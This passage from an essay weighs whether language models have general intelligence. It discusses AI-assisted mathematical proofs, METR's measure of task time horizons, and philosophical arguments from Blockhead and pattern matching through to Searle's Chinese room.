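The exponent is n times 1/√(log n). The factor 1/√(log n) eventually falls below any fixed c as n grows, but slowly, from about 0.38 for a thousand variables to 0.27 for a million. The refutation therefore matters for theory but doesn't make large puzzles easy to solve in practice. Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, would have preferred the proof to come from a human who could explain their thinking.

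Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns a function whose zeros carry information about how the prime numbers are distributed, and it states that all the zeros are complex numbers with a real part of 1/2, apart from a simple series at the negative even integers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

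Few people expected this so soon. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve any of the remaining Millennium Prize problems, including this one, by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

AI has therefore met the third tier in mathematics, although a model did not produce the Riemann proof alone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he chose the direction, combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A human mathematician who made the same contribution as Claude would still have made a breakthrough.

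It is less clear whether these proofs contain new concepts. Tao had said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, combined in ways nobody had managed before. But he told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different at first glance. No human fully understands that proof yet, so mathematicians can't say how much of it is new.

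The results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't produce original proofs. The distinction between interpolating and extrapolating has always been hard to apply to these models. A commenter on Leiter's blog who has written with Millière explained that when data have many dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the range of the old ones. For example, if a new case has a 99 percent chance of falling within the range of past examples on each of 1,000 independent features, the chance that it does so on all of them is about 0.004 percent.

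However, proofs are evidence of depth more than breadth. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. A model could then settle a famous conjecture and still struggle to plan a wedding. Chen and colleagues still have to rely on the first two tiers for evidence of breadth.

### A steady doubling

The mathematical results look like a sudden leap, but broader measurements look more gradual. One such measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which the organization METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, its horizon is two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

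On November 20, the day of the Riemann proof, METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. That is one doubling every 4.2 months over the 20 months, though the comparison is inexact because the tasks changed.

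A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 0.6 percent a day, so no particular day stands out as the one when models became capable. Someone who needs one kind of job done may still notice a large change. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the horizon doubles a model's odds of completing an eight-hour task:

| Time horizon | Chance of completing an eight-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% |
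| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 67% |
| 64 hours | 89% |

Going from the first row to the last takes six doublings, or just under 22 months at the current rate, which is fast by the standards of most technologies. The chance of success never rises by more than about 5 percentage points in a month, but an employer who tried a model only at the start and end of that period would describe the change as a jump.

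The trend is evidence that progress on these tasks has been gradual over time. It is much weaker evidence about size, because the models also differ in their training and in how long they reason before answering. It also doesn't rule out changes in kind inside the models. The trend looks steady only when measured in doublings, and it keeps getting steeper when measured in hours.

### Answers from a stored table

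Some critics deny that any of these outputs could establish intelligence. Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine from 1981, gives intelligent answers by finding them in a stored table. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used such a table against the *Nature* argument:

1. A large enough table could handle any task that people set and answer by keyboard.
2. Nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who filled it in.
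3. A system can therefore produce all the right outputs without being intelligent.
4. Outputs alone therefore can't prove that a system is intelligent.

Chen and colleagues argued that we judge other people by their behavior without looking inside their heads, so it would be biased to demand more of a machine. Maudlin replied that we also know other people are human, and that we have good reason to think they reach their answers in much the same way as we do and aren't secretly using a phone. He compared this to shopping for fruit. A glance is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that skilled manufacturers have been making imitations.

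One reply is that such a table could not exist. Suppose a person contributes only 100 tokens to a conversation, and each could be any of 100,000. The table would need an entry for each of

100,000^100 = 10^500

possible conversations. Most of these would be gibberish. If only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10^100 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

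A real network could store only a tiny fraction of this table. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, Kimi K3 could hold about 10^13 bits. Even if each answer took only one bit, the chance that it had stored the answer to a randomly chosen one of those 10^100 conversations would be about one in 10^87. Real conversations are not random, and models have certainly stored answers to many common questions. But a model that does well in long conversations nobody has had before must be working out most of its answers from what different conversations have in common.

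Maudlin called the size of the table "true but beside the point". He wanted to show that right answers and intelligence are different things, and an impossible example can do that as well as a possible one. He argued that accepting this leaves open how large or complicated an unintelligent system must be to produce the right outputs. He thinks language models have now shown that such a system can be much smaller than the universe.

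Maudlin is right that outputs don't logically guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues don't claim that they do. They write that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates. Maudlin himself describes judging intelligence from behavior as an inference to the best explanation, and such an inference depends heavily on which explanations are feasible. If no lookup table could produce a model's answers, we can dismiss that explanation and compare the ones that remain, such as a general method of reasoning or a huge number of shallow rules of thumb.

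He also assumes that language models are unintelligent when he remarks on what they have shown, but that is the question in dispute. To settle it by his own standard, we would have to know whether the models work in a way "appropriately similar" to ours. Researchers can partly investigate this by looking inside networks, as they did with the small network that adds by rotating angles. It produces the same sums as a lookup table, but by a procedure that a person could recognize as addition.

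Critics who care about mechanism don't have to identify the point where a network switches from recalling answers to calculating them. Recall and calculation are different kinds of method, even though the same network moved gradually from one to the other when adding numbers.

### Pattern matching as part of intelligence

Other researchers accept that language models match patterns but deny that this counts against the models. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) tested how much models can recover from patterns alone. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in ordinary passages with random made-up words, but kept the word order, small words such as "the" and endings such as "-ing". One passage began "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol".

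Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated that passage as an explanation of how US federal law overrides state law, which was the subject of the original. The original came from a published paper that the model might have seen in training, so the researchers also used texts too new to have been in the training data. They turned a phrase from an ESPN article published the same day into "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". The numbers and sentence structure were enough to suggest football, and Gemini correctly translated the phrase as "had 88 receptions for 884 yards".

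The translations also contained many mistakes. Gemini named the wrong teams, and where the original said a player had been underpaid, it wrote that his team had put him on waivers. OpenAI's o3 turned a question about whether Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw into one about MSG. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 came much closer, producing a question about smoked beef from a Dutch supermarket. These are a few chosen examples, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say a full account of their results is still to come.

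The examples do show a kind of pattern matching very different from retrieval. The word "plonges" has no meaning outside that passage, so nobody could look it up. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas compare the process to reading a blurred word, which may be illegible by itself but clear in a sentence. In both cases, many weak clues together rule out all but one reading.

They also argue that much human thinking works this way. Most adults can define an even number, yet they often mistake numbers like 798 for odd ones. Some people who know that any three-sided shape is a triangle still leave out triangles whose sides all have different lengths. An ordinary computer program doesn't make such mistakes, because it applies the same rule to every number or triangle. In their view, people can do rigorous mathematics partly because they have tools such as written numerals, diagrams and language.

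This supports the idea that pattern recognition and general intelligence are not opposites, but it doesn't show that more and better pattern matching would be enough to produce general intelligence. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call pattern matching a key ingredient, and they say people needed notations and other tools to go further. Current AI systems have some of these tools, since they can write out their reasoning and run programs.

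In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson used the name "Justaism" for the habit of dismissing a model as "just a" next-token predictor or "just a" giant autocomplete, and therefore unable to do anything very important. He answered the objection that a model only seems to interpret sentences and learn by saying that it would then only seem to change civilization.

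Aaronson argues, as Millière and Buckner do by comparing a model to a piano, that a true description of how something works at one level does not limit what it can do. He treats whether AI truly thinks as a separate question, which he believes someone could answer either way whatever AI turns out to be able to do. His argument therefore works against people who call AI "just a" something and conclude that it will fail, but not against Maudlin, who accepts the outputs and asks what produced them.

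Aaronson also complained that skeptics keep moving the goalposts. In his account, they treated chess as the height of human insight until a computer won, then Go, and then the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had bet $100 that AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2026, and Chen and colleagues already counted olympiad gold among the results achieved. But moving the goalposts can be reasonable. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and could do nothing else, which showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence. It would be unreasonable to draw the same lesson from every new success, because then no achievement could count as evidence of general intelligence.

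### Intelligence without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the single scale of intelligence that both sides of that dispute tend to picture, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence above. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But there are countless kinds of goals and environments, and they think any way of listing and weighting them is arbitrary. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula might give it a very different score.

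They conclude that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". All intelligences, including ours, are narrow in some ways. A person can't detect electric fields in water, as some animals can, or work out a hundred digits of pi in their head. Generality is a matter of degree, and it varies along a huge number of dimensions.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe typical human intelligence as familiar and AI as strange. A strange intelligence can outperform every human at one task and then make a mistake that no human would make. For example, small changes that people can't see may make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Critics often treat such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite research that found classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions,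 which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence.

The same reasoning limits what a success can show. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, such scores may correlate with many other abilities, but the correlation need not hold for a system with a different design. So neither a brilliant result in mathematics nor a bizarre failure establishes whether a model is competent elsewhere.

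The lack of a single scale doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. Consider three imaginary systems:

| System | Score for mathematics | Score for running a household |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

A ranks above B only if mathematics counts for more than four ninths of the total, but C ranks last under any weighting. This suggests a more precise definition of a clear case, in which a system is clearly general if it qualifies under every reasonable weighting. Supervaluationists treat vague words the same way.

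By this test, the *Nature* claim is harder to defend than it first seems. A weighting that gave a large share to physical skills, or to remembering what happened last month without notes, might exclude current models. Chen and colleagues could answer that no reasonable weighting would do this, because it would also exclude people everyone considers intelligent, such as Stephen Hawking. The disagreement is then about which abilities matter, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily settle it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the essay, makes a similar point. It calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of abilities and answers the question in the essay's title with yes in one sense and no in another.

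A single number may be more useful than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, because Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained most of the variation in models' test scores. But this factor might not predict how well a model perceives its surroundings or controls a robot, which their tests didn't cover.

### The view that humans are not general either

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and deny that people are generally intelligent. They think we call ourselves general only because we measure generality by what we can do. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, and we don't notice what we're bad at.

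Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever. He is extraordinary compared with other people but weak compared with a modern chess program, which isn't especially hard to write. They think this shows that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is less bad than the others. But the example is mainly about depth of skill in one task. Carlsen can also drive, cook and learn a new language, which the chess program can't do.

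Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that nobody has enough of these, and that real brains can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made the related point at Daily Nous that a universal computer can imitate any other computer, but usually much more slowly. He added that if intelligence includes speed, the universal computer might be much less intelligent than the machine it imitates.

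Arithmetic supports the claim about possible problems. An input of 50 bits, roughly six typed letters, has about 10^15 possible values. If the right answers to a yes-or-no question about these inputs follow no pattern, a system has to store all 10^15 answers, about 100 times what Kimi K3 could hold by the earlier estimate. Every finite system, including the brain, fails in the same way on slightly longer inputs.

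But nearly all of these problems are of no interest to anyone, because their answers follow no pattern. A standard that no possible system could meet can't help us tell a person from a pocket calculator. Goldfeder and colleagues would agree, and they propose dropping the term "general". They would rather ask how quickly a system learns new tasks, and aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do. Speed of learning is also a matter of degree, so their proposal adds no natural cutoff.

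Chen and colleagues considered the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, which they called coherent but too far from most discussions of AI to pursue. The view barely weakens their comparative conclusion, because if people are not generally intelligent, models can also lack general intelligence and still be as general as people. The more serious disagreement is about language. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that ability with language alone is not enough, citing a test proposed by Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

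### Whether any amount of scale could be enough

Some critics believe that larger models will always lack something. Leiter points to research which found that language models deciding legal cases reason more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to models learning from written opinions, while judges are often influenced by considerations they never write down. More parameters wouldn't supply those considerations, but different training data might, so the objection is more to the models' source of information than to neural networks.

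The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) makes a more fundamental objection in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, insisting that we have to settle what intelligence is before we ask how to detect it. He argues that a computer only processes symbols according to their form, and that no such process ever produces meaning. In his view, more data can make a computer's imitation of understanding more convincing but can't make it understand.

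Feser's argument, like the heap argument, implies that no added parameter ever makes the difference, but it gives a separate reason, which is that processing symbols can't produce meaning. Adding 2 to an even number never makes it odd, and that claim isn't a fallacy because we can prove that each step leaves the number even. If Feser is right, the size of a network is irrelevant in the same way, and no threshold exists.

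The argument then depends on his premise, whose best-known defense is a 1980 thought experiment by John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers are excellent, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either.

A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and a part can lack what the whole has, just as no single nerve cell understands Chinese in the brain of someone who does. If meaning could never arise from parts that react only to the physical form of signals, brains made of such parts couldn't understand anything either. Feser therefore needs another difference between brains and computers, and people who think brains work entirely by physical signals will doubt there is one.

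Chen and colleagues don't really answer this objection. They write that a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan, another commenter at Daily Nous, noted that this conflicts with Searle's argument, which Chen and colleagues never address. Anyone who accepts Searle's conclusion will say that a system could make all the right predictions without understanding anything. For the same reason, the Riemann proof can't refute Feser, whose view is about whether a larger network will understand its solutions, not which problems it will solve.
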